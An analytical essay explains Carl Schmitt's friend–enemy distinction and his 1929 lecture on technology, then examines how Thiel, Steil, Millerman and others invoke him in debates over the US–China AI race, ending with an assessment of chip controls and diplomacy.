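# Carl Schmitt's friend–enemy distinction in critiques of the AI race

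## What did Schmitt mean by friend and enemy?

The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) proposed the friend–enemy distinction as a criterion of politics in his short 1932 book, *The Concept of the Political* (English edition 2007). Schmitt held that a conflict becomes political when it is intense enough for people to group themselves as friends and enemies, with war between them as a real possibility. He called whatever reaches that intensity "the political". Scholars still argue over the book, partly because of this claim and partly because Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933.

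Schmitt's name now comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence because so much of the discussion is about the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes an American narrative that a race is already under way, and cites a US commission that in 2024 called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". The term *AI race* here describes AI development as a contest that one country will win. The idea draws on *techno-nationalism*, the view that a nation's security and standing depend on its technological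 lead and that the state should therefore secure that lead. *AI nationalism* applies this view to AI, holding that each nation should develop and control its own AI in its own interest. E-International Relations' *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future* finds Chinese and Indian versions as well as an American one, and uses the term to cover efforts to build national values into code. Much criticism of the race is practical. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks on which capabilities a country would lead, by how much and for how long. A few critics draw on Schmitt. E-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* compares the investor Peter Thiel's picture of America's place in the world with Schmitt's construction of an enemy for Germany. Steil, in *Reading Schmitt in Beijing*, invokes him to explain how China's rise provoked an illiberal turn in the United States. The Lowy Institute's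 *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* comes close to Schmitt's own test when it answers that this depends on whether the two countries are in an existential struggle.

### The text and its author

Schmitt first published the thesis as a journal article in 1927 and expanded it into the book of 1932. The Weimar Republic, Germany's parliamentary state since 1919, was in its last years, and both Nazis and communists were using elections to work against it. According to George Schwab, the book's translator, Schmitt wanted the republic's leaders to recognise their enemies in time and to give only parties that did not aim to subvert the state the right to compete for power. President Hindenburg did not do so, and in January 1933 he made Hitler chancellor.

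Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in May 1933. As the political theorist Tracy Strong recounts in a foreword to the English edition, he defended the regime's policies in print, and some of these works were openly antisemitic. After an SS journal attacked him in 1936, he lost most of his party offices but kept his chair at the University of Berlin under Hermann Göring's protection. After the war the Allies held him for eighteen months without charging him, and he never held a university post again.

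### A test of intensity

Schmitt begins the book by objecting that writers usually explained the political by the state and the state by the political, which he calls "an unsatisfactory circle" (p. 20 of Schwab's translation). The circle did little harm while the state was separate from society. Once the two merge, as he thought they must in a democracy, religion, education and the economy can all become affairs of state, and the word "political" no longer distinguishes anything (p. 22). He therefore looked for a distinction that would define politics as good and evil define morality, or profitable and unprofitable define economics, and settled on friend and enemy (p. 26).

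Schmitt offers the friend–enemy distinction as a criterion of the political, not an exhaustive definition (p. 26). The criterion is how intense a conflict is, not what it is about. Friend and enemy mark the utmost degree to which people can unite or separate (p. 26), and a conflict over any subject can become political if it grows intense enough. A church that wages war on the members of another church has become a political body, and so has a social class once it treats the opposing class as a real enemy and fights it (p. 37). Even pacifism would become political if pacifists hated war enough to go to war against non-pacifists (p. 36). School policy and competition for party office are political only in a derived, weaker sense (pp. 30–32).

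Because only intensity counts, the criterion does not depend on any other kind of judgement. The enemy "need not be morally evil or aesthetically ugly", and need not be an economic competitor; doing business with him may even be advantageous (p. 27). People tend to portray their enemies as wicked because the political division, as the strongest, draws support from the others, but Schmitt attributes this to emotion and does not make it part of the concept. Equally, a group may do economic damage or behave badly without being an enemy.

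What does make an enemy is harder to pin down. Schmitt calls him "the other, the stranger", someone "existentially something different and alien" (p. 27). A few lines later the question has become whether the adversary intends to negate one's way of life. The philosopher Karl Löwith, whose reading *The Friend and the Enemy* (2025) takes up, saw Schmitt swinging between two ideas here: that a group is an enemy because of what it is, and that a group becomes an enemy because of what it threatens to do. (*The Friend and the Enemy* rejects the second reading and traces enmity to Schmitt's theology, above all to the katechon, the biblical "restrainer" that holds back the Antichrist.)

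The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *Carl Schmitt and Antisemitism*, objects to the "stranger" passage by citing his father, who served in the US Navy in the Second World War and nearly died in the Philippines, yet did not regard the Germans and the Japanese as existentially alien. That is a good objection to the first of Löwith's two ideas. It does not affect the second, because Sunstein's father certainly had enemies in the sense of people his country was fighting.

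### The public enemy

Schmitt's enemy is a public enemy, an opponent of the whole community, rather than someone a person hates or has quarreled with (pp. 28–29). Latin calls the public enemy *hostis* and the private one *inimicus*, while German, like English, has one word for both. A public enemy exists when, at least potentially, "one fighting collectivity of people confronts a similar collectivity" (p. 28), and nobody has to hate him personally. Schmitt argues that the Gospel's "Love your enemies" concerns private quarrels, because the Latin text uses *inimicos*. He adds that in a thousand years of war with Muslim powers, it never occurred to a Christian to surrender Europe out of love for the other side (p. 29).

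Suppose a woman runs a machine-tool factory near a border. A firm on the other side undersells her until she has to dismiss half her staff. Despite the harm it does her, that firm is a competitor. She has also fought with her neighbor over a fence for ten years and would be glad to see him ruined. He is a private enemy, an *inimicus*. Her best customer, an old friend from university, lives across the border too. If the two states reach the point where each might have to fight the other, that friend belongs to the public enemy, the *hostis*, though she can still like him and, for a while, sell to him. The rival firm then belongs to the public enemy as well, but not because of its prices. The trade dispute would itself become political only if it grew strong enough to set the two peoples against each other in this way.

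"Might have to fight" is meant literally. The concepts of friend, enemy and combat get their meaning from "the real possibility of physical killing" (p. 33), and Schmitt expressly excludes competition, intellectual controversy and the sense in which all of life is a struggle. War does not have to be common or desirable, and the reasonable policy may well be to avoid it (p. 33). It is neither the aim nor the content of politics (p. 34). It only has to remain possible. (Leo Strauss, an early reviewer, objected that Schmitt wavers between reporting this as a fact and defending it as an ideal, as the writer Damon Linker summarises the point.)

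Under Schmitt's criterion, a nation need not remain another nation's friend or enemy forever, and a state may stay neutral (pp. 34–35). Neutrality makes sense, however, only where others might go to war. A world in which war had become impossible could still have competitions and intrigues of every kind, but for Schmitt it would have no politics (p. 35).

### Who decides

For Schmitt, enmity means possible war, so someone has to judge whether that possibility is at hand. He leaves the judgement to the parties themselves, not to a general norm fixed in advance or a "disinterested and therefore neutral third party" (p. 27). This is because the group's members would have to kill and die, which in his view no ideal, programme or legal rule can justify, only a threat to their own way of life (pp. 48–49). An outsider does not face that threat. A people that lets an outsider choose its enemies gives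 up the one decision that makes it independent, and he thinks it is then no longer politically free (p. 49).

In the modern world the deciding body is normally the state. It holds the *jus belli*, the power to decide on war, and with it the right to demand that its members be ready to die and to kill (pp. 45–46). Some theorists concluded from Bismarck's failed campaigns against the Catholic Church and the socialist movement in Germany that the state was only one association among many. Schmitt answers that neither the Church nor the labour unions could have stopped Bismarck from going to war (pp. 42–43). If they had been strong enough to prevent a war but unable to decide on one themselves, Germany would have ceased to be a political unit (p. 39).

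Schmitt writes of participants who judge a situation "correctly" (p. 27) and of telling "the real friend and the real enemy" apart (p. 37), so a state can presumably judge wrongly. But he gives nobody the standing to correct it. If a government misreads a rival's intentions, or invents a threat for its own purposes, its decision is still final.

The state may also use this power within its borders, naming a domestic enemy in a crisis (pp. 46–47). In 1932 Schmitt's definition supported his case for shutting the Nazis and the communists out of power. A year later the Nazis controlled the state and named its enemies, and Schmitt wrote in their defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* reports that a group of sympathetic scholars thinks his Weimar analysis can be separated from his support for Nazism. Strong is less sure. He finds that most of Schmitt's thinking stayed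 the same throughout his life, and believes that Schmitt came to see the regime's opponents as real enemies who threatened German identity. On Strong's account, Schmitt's ideas did not commit anyone to supporting Nazism, but they left that possible. That seems right, because the criterion requires a state to distinguish its enemies but gives nobody else grounds to dispute its choice.

### Competitors, debaters and "humanity"

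Schmitt argues mainly against liberalism, by which he means a doctrine that starts from the individual's freedom and property and limits the state with checks. He argues that liberalism has no place for enemies and instead turns the enemy into a competitor in economics and "a debating adversary" in the realm of ideas (p. 28). Battle likewise becomes competition and discussion (p. 71). As his main evidence, he cites Benjamin Constant, the Swiss-French liberal who argued in 1814 that the age of war was giving way to an age of commerce because peaceful exchange was now the better way to obtain the goods of life (p. 75).

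Schmitt replies that those who hold economic power have their own means of force. They can cut off credit, embargo raw materials or wreck a currency, and they will describe a victim's attempt to break free as violence (pp. 77–78). The industrialist and statesman Walther Rathenau had said that economics, and no longer politics, was destiny. Schmitt answers that politics remains destiny and that economics has become political (p. 78). He is thus accusing liberals of calling real enemies competitors. By his own criterion, calling a competitor an enemy is just as much a mistake, but he spends far less time on it.

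Schmitt's second complaint about liberal language concerns the word "humanity". He argues that humanity as such cannot wage war, since it has no enemy, "at least not on this planet" (p. 54). A state that says it fights for humanity claims a word that belongs to everyone and denies it to the other side. An opponent who stands outside humanity has no claim to the treatment that an ordinary enemy can expect. He becomes a monster to be destroyed, not just driven back behind his borders, and the war becomes more inhuman because of its humane purpose (pp. 36, 54). Schmitt thinks the Kellogg Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war as a means of national policy, could only make outlaws of particular states and could not outlaw war itself (pp. 50–51). He also notes that people had begun to speak of sanctions and "pacifications" instead of wars, and of a "disturber of peace" instead of an enemy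 (p. 79).

According to *The Friend and the Enemy*, Schmitt's later work modelled a better kind of enmity on the wars between European states from the sixteenth century to the nineteenth. He likened these wars to a duel, in which each side recognised the other as a lawful equal and neither treated the other as a criminal. In English, Schwab calls an opponent protected by rules an "enemy" and one to whom no quarter is due a "foe", and he concedes that Schmitt did not yet see this difference very clearly in 1932.

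The warning is persuasive because claims to fight for all mankind can remove limits on how a war is fought. But states can also abandon those limits without making such a claim. The Nazi regime, which Schmitt served from 1933, fought wars of extermination in the name of one race.

### Technology as neutral ground

In 1929, between the article and the book, Schmitt gave a lecture in Barcelona called "The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations". He added it to the 1932 edition, and it is on pages 80 to 96 of the English edition. The lecture is about Europe's wish for an area of life where people can stop fighting, and the belief that technology is that area.

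Schmitt divides four centuries of European thought by what he calls their central domains, the fields through which each age expected to solve all its other problems (p. 86). The central domain was theology in the sixteenth century, metaphysics and natural science in the seventeenth, humanitarian morality in the eighteenth and economics in the nineteenth. In a moral age every problem looks like a problem of education, and in an economic age every problem looks like one of producing and distributing goods. He is describing Europe's intellectual vanguard, not stating a law of history, and he allows that people in one country, or even one family, may live in different stages at once (pp. 82–83).

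Europeans made these moves in search of agreement. After the religious wars, they gave up theology as their common ground because they could not agree on it, and looked for another (p. 89). Each time, though, the new ground became "another arena of struggle" (p. 90). Wars of religion gave way to national wars and then to economic ones. This connects the lecture to the book, because the central domain also shapes what the decisive groupings of friends and enemies will be about (p. 87). Princes once decided the religion of their territories, and Schmitt says the Soviet state had done the same with an economic system (p. 88).

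By the twentieth century, technology seemed to offer a final neutral ground. The post office delivers parcels whatever is in them, and radio carries any kind of news (p. 90). Technical problems have "something refreshingly factual about them", and people of every nation, class and religion enjoy the same conveniences (p. 91). Schmitt saw this as a kind of faith that technical progress would solve every other problem and bring peace (pp. 85, 95).

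Schmitt thought this faith in technology's neutrality rested on a confusion. Earlier domains had seemed neutral because people hoped to reach agreement in them, whereas technology seems neutral because it can serve any purpose. But "precisely because it serves all, it is not neutral" (p. 91). Any people, religion or army can use it as a weapon, and the more useful the weapon, the more likely they are to use it. Technical knowledge alone does not determine what technology is used for. The printing press led to freedom of the press, but in Schmitt's own time a broadcasting monopoly controlled radio and censors controlled film (p. 92). He could accept calling technology neutral in the sense that it can serve any purpose, and still argue that a tool equally open to both sides gives them no reason to stop fighting and can intensify peace or war alike (p. 95).

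Schmitt therefore thought that the search for neutral ground had ended and that "every strong politics" would use technology (p. 95). He called the twentieth century the century of technology only provisionally. Its real character would depend on which kind of politics was strong enough to master the new technology, and on "which type of genuine friend-enemy groupings can develop on this new ground" (p. 95). He did not name the groupings. But the lecture opens with the Russians, who he said had the vitality to seize Europe's knowledge and technology as weapons (p. 80). Strong reads its last two paragraphs as a call for the West to take up the conflict with communism.

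## Who applies Schmitt to AI, and what do they claim?

Very little writing explicitly connects Schmitt to the AI race. The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data-analytics company Palantir, drew on Schmitt long before the current race and now uses some of the same ideas to argue against AI regulation. Critics use Schmitt to explain Thiel or how competition with China has affected American government. The philosophy teacher Michael Millerman presents Schmitt as a way for supporters of open-source AI to see which side they are on. Other current writing on Schmitt concerns foreign policy more broadly. Mathias Risse, for example, calls Trump an agent of "Schmittian world order" for his talk of annexing Canada and Greenland.

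### Thiel's essay on the enemy

Thiel's *The Straussian Moment*, presented at Stanford in 2004 and published in 2007, starts with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Thiel argues that modern Western political thought, from Adam Smith to Marx, treats people as economic actors and so could not account for Osama bin Laden, who inherited a fortune and cared more about the next life than this one. In his account, the Enlightenment stopped asking what human beings are and what they should live for because too many people had died fighting over that question in Europe's religious wars. He turns to Schmitt for the opposite view, that people will always divide over the question and have to take sides.

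Thiel takes two points about enemies from Schmitt. Politics reaches its height when people recognise the enemy "in concrete clarity", and those who declare that they have no enemies end up helping the other side. Thiel thought the West was making this mistake, because Bin Laden believed he was fighting a religious war while Western governments preferred to speak of police action against a few criminals. Thiel argues that a side whose members value their own lives above everything will run from an enemy who keeps fighting. It will lose however great its technological superiority, which makes the argument awkward for techno-nationalists.

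Thiel then turns against Schmitt. He argues that if the West recovered the faith of the crusaders and fought Islam as ferociously as bin Laden fought the West, its victory would be Pyrrhic, because it would destroy whatever distinguishes the modern West from its attackers. He warns that "one must choose one's enemies well, for one will soon be just like them." This resembles the view of René Girard, his teacher at Stanford, that people become rivals by copying one another's desires. Thiel adds that nuclear weapons have made Schmitt's drastic solutions impossible. He ends by ruling out a return to Schmitt's conception of the political and advising the Christian statesman to side with peace in every close case.

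Thiel makes the essay's case for secret intelligence while discussing Leo Strauss, the early reviewer of Schmitt's book. He thinks that America's checks and balances stop any single politician from acting boldly, and that open debate about the ugly things a society does to survive would weaken its defence. Strauss had written that even the most just society needs espionage, which suspends some ordinary rules of right. Thiel therefore prefers Echelon, which he describes as "the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services", to the United Nations and its inconclusive debates as the path to a global American peace. It is less clear how firmly he holds this view, since he begins the next part of the essay by saying he suspects that Strauss's project misses something fundamental. The essay does not mention China or AI.

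### The katechon and the Antichrist lectures

*The Straussian Moment* also contains the theology for which Thiel has since become known. Thiel reads Schmitt as fearing that only the Antichrist could unite the world, and would do so by promising people "peace and security". The katechon is whatever delays the Antichrist. The word comes from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, in which a restrainer holds back a lawless adversary until the appointed time. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife points out that Paul never explains what the restrainer is. Early Christian writers such as Tertullian took it to be the Roman Empire.

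Schmitt first wrote about the katechon in a 1942 essay, according to e-flux. His examples included the emperor Franz Joseph, who held off the break-up of the Habsburg Empire simply by staying alive, and the Czech president Tomáš Masaryk, who helped slow the advance of communism. Schmitt most wanted to restrain the unification of the world under one economic and technical plan, and he accused Roosevelt's America of unintentionally hastening it. Thiel has the same fear. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* quotes an interview in which he describes the katechon as the force that "holds back the totalitarian one-world state".

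The idea of the katechon, or restrainer, is so open that almost any government could use it to justify itself by claiming to hold off something worse. Thiel seems aware of this risk. Ferraresi (2025) reports that T-shirts at Thiel's Oxford lectures read "Don't immanentize the katechon", a warning against identifying the restrainer with any actual power.

Thiel gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025 and repeated them near the Vatican in March 2026. He also published two essays on the Antichrist with Sam Wolfe in the religious journal *First Things*. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his 'Antichrist' theory* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Thiel's Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks about safety and uses the fear of climate change, nuclear war and AI to gain authority over the whole world, whereas an earlier age might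 have pictured a mad scientist. Thiel considers the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who unwittingly call for the treaties and moratoriums that such a ruler would need. He has since extended the argument to Pope Leo XIV, who is open to AI regulation.

*EA as Antichrist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarizing Thiel's views, gives a further reason why AI matters to this theory. Thiel expects the Antichrist's global state to be stagnant, and he regards AI as the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. His view implies that people who want to halt AI by international agreement are doing the Antichrist's work, whatever they intend.

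The lectures use Schmitt's theology but leave out most of his account of the enemy. Schmitt's public enemy need not be evil, as the Antichrist is by definition, and it must be a group able to fight, which Thunberg is not. Casting opponents as the Antichrist's helpers is closer to what Schmitt disliked about wars fought for "humanity", which deny the other side the standing of an ordinary enemy. Lichtenberg, who doesn't mention Schmitt, makes the related complaint that if regulators are legionnaires of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss AI regulation with them in good faith.

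### Does "Antichrist" mean China?

The philosophers Giorgio Cesarale and Matteo Pasquinelli, writing in e-flux in June 2026, think Thiel's real subject is China. In their reading, Thiel used Schmitt in his 2004 paper to teach the West that it must recognise its enemies, and recommended digital intelligence barely a year after co-founding a company to supply it. They argue that he uses the Antichrist to name decoy enemies, from European social democrats to coronavirus researchers, and that behind these stands China, the only power able to challenge American dominance. They also say that the American economy is stagnating, that AI, its one new source of growth, has reached its limits, and that technology companies have turned to the state for contracts and public data. They conclude that Thiel's theology is marketing that hides the privatisation of signals intelligence (the interception of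 communications) behind a promise of supremacy over China in AI.

Much of this depends on linking the Antichrist to China, and the evidence for that link is thin. Cesarale and Pasquinelli write that Thiel "himself has confirmed" it, but they cite no source for this. They do quote a 2022 interview, but there he equates the Antichrist with "the one-world totalitarian state". Reason (2025), which obtained recordings of the San Francisco lectures, reports that Thiel does not explicitly say who the Antichrist is. In an interview in the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, he names Nero and perhaps Napoleon as earlier types of the Antichrist, men who aspired to rule the world.

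China could still fit that description, and Cesarale and Pasquinelli say that Thiel imagines an alliance of China and the United Nations as today's one-world project. But Thiel has little need of a code word for China, since they estimate that almost a third of the 2022 interview is about it. In that interview, he recommends innovation as the way to beat a country too populous to defeat in war.

They also misread him in two places. They attribute to him the claim that a world state is "a logical impossibility", but in the essay he is describing Schmitt's position. And they say that he merges the katechon with the Antichrist, but in the interview that Genealogies of Modernity quotes, he treats the katechon as holding back the Antichrist.

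A narrower version of their argument does not depend on what the Antichrist stands for. Thiel is openly hostile to China, the company he co-founded sells data analysis to Western governments and armies, and he attacks people in his lectures who would slow AI by treaty. Discrediting those people helps anyone who wants to race. The charge of marketing is harder to sustain, because Thiel gave the San Francisco lectures behind closed doors and banned mobile phones, which makes little sense as advertising unless the audience were the customers. The record better supports Lichtenberg's more cautious reading that the theology may be sincere but gives a cosmic mandate to political commitments Thiel already had.

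Cesarale and Pasquinelli describe the major AI companies as apparently at a standstill, but in 2026 AI advanced very quickly, with major results in mathematics and the sciences. Most of the argument about contracts holds without that premise, because a company that sells security software can profit from fear of China in a boom as easily as in a slump, and governments are likely to want the product more as it improves. However, the argument no longer explains Thiel's motive, because he can hardly be distracting workers and investors from a technical failure that did not happen.

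### Steil on Washington and Beijing

Benn Steil, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, applies Schmitt to both the Chinese and American governments. In *Reading Schmitt in Beijing* (2025), he recalls that Americans hoped trade would make China liberal. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its economy has since grown by 1,400 percent under one-party rule. He argues that the United States then became more like China. He cites studies that link the loss of manufacturing jobs to political polarisation, and he also points to presidents' growing use of emergency and national-security powers. The White House first used these powers against Chinese competition and espionage. In Trump's second term, it has used them for tariffs, sanctions and export bans that go well beyond any Chinese threat.

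This argument draws more on Schmitt's idea of the sovereign than on his friend–enemy distinction. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning whoever can declare an emergency and set the law aside. The two ideas are connected here because a foreign enemy is a good reason to declare an emergency.

Steil's companion essay, *The Nazi Scholar Inspiring China's Intelligentsia*, which NewsDay reprinted, describes Schmitt's Chinese readers. They began to notice him in the late 1980s, when some scholars wanted to combine central political control with market reforms. In 1987 the law professor Dong Fanyu cited him to argue that the Communist Party's founding of the state came before the constitution and so put the Party above the law. Liu Xiaofeng, who defends Maoism and calls himself a "cultural Christian", published influential writings on Schmitt between 1998 and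 2002, and by 2006 most of Schmitt's important works were available in Chinese. In 2018 Liu combined Schmitt with Marx to predict that the United States would "be squeezed out of Asia", as it had once squeezed Europe out of the Western Hemisphere.

Steil argues that these ideas justify much of what the Party does, including its pre-emptive moves against enemies at home and abroad, but he does not show that they cause it. He concedes that Xi Jinping's pronouncements never refer to Schmitt. He also says that promoting Schmitt is a sure way for scholars to win the Party's favour, which suggests that they may be following policy as much as shaping it. Jiantao Liu's *Carl Schmitt, Liu Xiaofeng, and the Longevity of Chinese Empire* (2024) describes a narrower enthusiasm for Schmitt, in "some academic circles", especially among those working on political philosophy.

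Steil's essay on the Chinese readers does not mention AI, and *Reading Schmitt in Beijing* bases its argument on trade, jobs and emergency powers. Anyone who wants to extend either essay to the AI race also has to reconcile that race with the Schmitt whom Liu Xiaofeng admires, who wanted several large regions, each under its own leading power and closed to interference from the others. A race that one country wins for the whole world would end that arrangement.

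### Open source as a fighting word

Millerman used Schmitt in a 2026 talk addressing supporters of open-source AI, who want developers to release models for anyone to download and adapt. In his notes, published on the Millerman School website, he cites Thiel's essay as evidence that Schmitt is a legitimate guide to the subject. He then discusses Schmitt's claim in *The Concept of the Political* that all political terms have "a polemical meaning", so nobody can understand a word such as "state" or "class" without knowing whom the speaker wants to combat or refute. Millerman suggests treating "open source", "closed source" and "frontier" in the same way.

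Millerman gives examples from both camps. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that it made no sense to open-source extremely potent AI. Millerman likens the closed laboratory to a "great restrainer", or katechon. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2024 that people need a diversity of AI assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. Millerman interprets LeCun's side as opposing the concentrated power of the laboratories.

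Millerman takes up the argument in Schmitt's 1929 lecture that technology is never neutral, and applies it to his own audience. He warns supporters of open source who say it is good for all humanity that talk of humanity hides the fact that they have opponents and are pursuing a political project against centralised power.

The advice to ask whom a word is directed against is useful. Open models look like a defence of freedom when the opponent is a large American laboratory, and like a threat to the United States when a Chinese company releases them. But the word "open" also describes a real difference between models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whom Millerman quotes, objected in 2024 that nobody can recall an open model once it is released, which is true regardless of who says it or why.

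Millerman moves rather quickly from polemical words to enemies. Sutskever and LeCun disagree about policy, but their camps have no prospect of fighting a war, so by Schmitt's test they are only debating. Millerman writes that between countries "we HAVE friends and enemies", and that the best AI is the surest way to help friends and hurt enemies. He borrows this formula from Polemarchus in Plato's *Republic*, who offers it as a definition of justice until Socrates persuades him to give it up. Schmitt's definition doesn't make China the enemy, because he leaves that decision to the state. The 1929 lecture doesn't oblige everyone to choose a side either, since Schmitt allowed that a state can stay neutral.

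Millerman also sees a deliberate attempt to make technology political again in *The Technological Republic* (2025), by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. Karp and Zamiska want Silicon Valley's engineers to work on national defence instead of more consumer apps, and Palantir published a 22-point summary of the book in April 2026. The book's attack on engineers who consider themselves neutral resembles Schmitt's lecture, but the comparison is Millerman's own. He quotes no passage in which Karp or Zamiska appeals to Schmitt, and he links the title to Plato. Their argument also doesn't depend on Schmitt's theory, because an engineer can believe she should help defend her country without believing that the distinction between friend and enemy defines politics.

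## Is the US–China AI race a friend–enemy grouping?

For Schmitt, two organised peoples are enemies when at least one sees the other as a threat to its way of life, when war between them is a real possibility, and when the political authority has decided that the other is an enemy. The United States and China are organised peoples who could go to war, but talk of a threat to a way of life comes mainly from Americans, and neither government has publicly declared the other an enemy. The most likely cause of a war is Taiwan, not AI, so even if the two countries are enemies, there is reason to doubt that the AI race made them so.

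### What companies and governments have said

Wang's January 2025 advertisement, which refers to an "AI War", uses the most warlike language. Its QR code led to a letter that, according to Transformer, warned that America risked falling behind and gave a five-point plan for winning the race. This treats China as a competitor. But Transformer also reports that Wang and other technology executives have argued for years that China poses an existential threat to American democracy, which treats it as an enemy.

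OpenAI combined the language of enmity and competition in a submission to the US government on 13 March 2025. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", a line quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). The line presents the party as hostile, but describes its aim as overtaking a competitor. In its submission, Google referred only to a "global AI competition".

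The Trump administration used the language of competition when it called its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 "Winning the AI Race". According to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*, the plan lists more than 90 federal actions for winning the race. In Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance had come closer to describing an enemy when he said that some authoritarian regimes, which he did not name, had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and undermine other nations' security.

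Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the clearest description of a public enemy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he writes that a lead in AI would let projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. The danger he describes is armed force rather than lost market share. Yet he also proposes in the same piece that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on the pace of AI development. In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he asks Washington to work with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

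Chinese official texts on AI from the same autumn name neither an enemy nor a race. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". According to China's official account of the September summit, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Phoenix's (凤凰网) *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, said at a dinner in New York in November that the historical logic of peaceful coexistence had not changed.

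These diplomatic texts were written around summits, so they were unlikely to call the other side an enemy even if their writers saw it as one. The Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, was blunter in May, just before Trump arrived in Beijing, when it called Taiwan "the first red line that cannot be crossed in China-U.S. relations", as Fortune's *Trump asks Xi to open up China* (2026) reports. The lines Fortune quotes concern territory and do not mention AI.

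### Does the rivalry meet Schmitt's conditions?

A friend–enemy grouping requires two organised collectivities. The two states qualify, but their AI companies do not, since OpenAI and a Chinese laboratory cannot go to war. It is less obvious that AI has sorted anyone else into friends and enemies. Amodei would like democracies to act together. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that such a coalition would be a closed group of states, while a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people inside and outside it. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, argues that only the United States and China are in a first-past-the-post race. Other states cannot secure every layer of the technology for themselves, from chips to models, and must choose between "different forms of managed dependency". Such a state might buy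 from both sides and stay neutral, as Schmitt allowed.

Amodei's essay and the executives' warnings about democracy both describe a threat to a way of life. Bauschard, who teaches debate, calls Amodei's argument "an incomplete link chain" because leading in AI models does not by itself produce an army of drones. Someone still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the equipment to where the fighting is. Bauschard adds that the two countries could lead in different things, one in models that solve hard mathematics and the other in putting AI into factories and hospitals.

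Schmitt would not let an outsider settle the matter with such an argument, but Bauschard is an American arguing with other Americans about whether the threat is real. He accepts that the United States needs defences against Chinese drones and cyberweapons. His objection shows that the threat is disputed within the group that would have to do the fighting. He also suggests that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it has little time left to act. That is plausible, though the Chinese statements quoted above contain no such claim.

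The dispute over Taiwan is enough to meet Schmitt's condition that combat be a real possibility. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi warned of a potential conflict if the two countries mishandled the issue, according to Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products per year*. AI could make such a war more likely. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the US gained a lasting advantage.

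This is a conjecture about what Chinese leaders might do, and it treats AI as a reason to fight sooner in a dispute much older than the AI race. The two countries could still go to war over Taiwan if AI progress stopped tomorrow, but it is much harder to say why they would fight over AI if they settled the Taiwan question.

For Schmitt, the political authority decides who the enemy is, so Wang, OpenAI and Amodei can only urge the American government to treat China as one. Those who can decide have said very different things. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, praised his "very special relationship" with "my friend" Xi. That settles little on Schmitt's terms, since a president may like a man whose country he might have to fight. Trump also tied the good relations to the two leaders,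 telling Xi that no problem would arise while both of them held power.

Amodei says he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous. But at the New York dinner, Bessent said that the two countries should put their shared goals above their competing interests. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after Shenzhen he said the United States did not want to separate its economy from China's: "We just need to de-risk." A government can reduce its dependence on a supplier that might one day become an enemy without having decided that it already is one.

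### Chips, open models and talks

Schmitt does not say that a state must announce its decision, so the two governments' actions also count as evidence. The United States began its broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, describes American efforts as aiming to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models. In 2025 the Trump administration loosened the controls by letting the chipmaker Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, and in December it agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. A week before the H200 decision, Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

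On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump called Xi his friend, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that the H200 remains the best chip China can buy under licence, and that Chinese buyers have ordered few because China is trying to build its own chips.

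In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting open Chinese models because they are cheap and work well. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

This trade does not prove that the two countries are not enemies, since Schmitt thought that doing business with an enemy could even be advantageous. The kinds of goods they trade are better evidence. The tariff cuts agreed in September cover $30 billion of "non-sensitive goods" in each direction, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Governments that sort goods in this way, and keep back their best chips, are thinking about what the other side could do with them. The H200 sales are evidence against enmity, because a government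 convinced that chips would decide a coming war would be foolish to sell good ones to the other side. But the Trump administration may not be convinced of this, or it may think that a China dependent on Nvidia is safer than one with its own chip industry.

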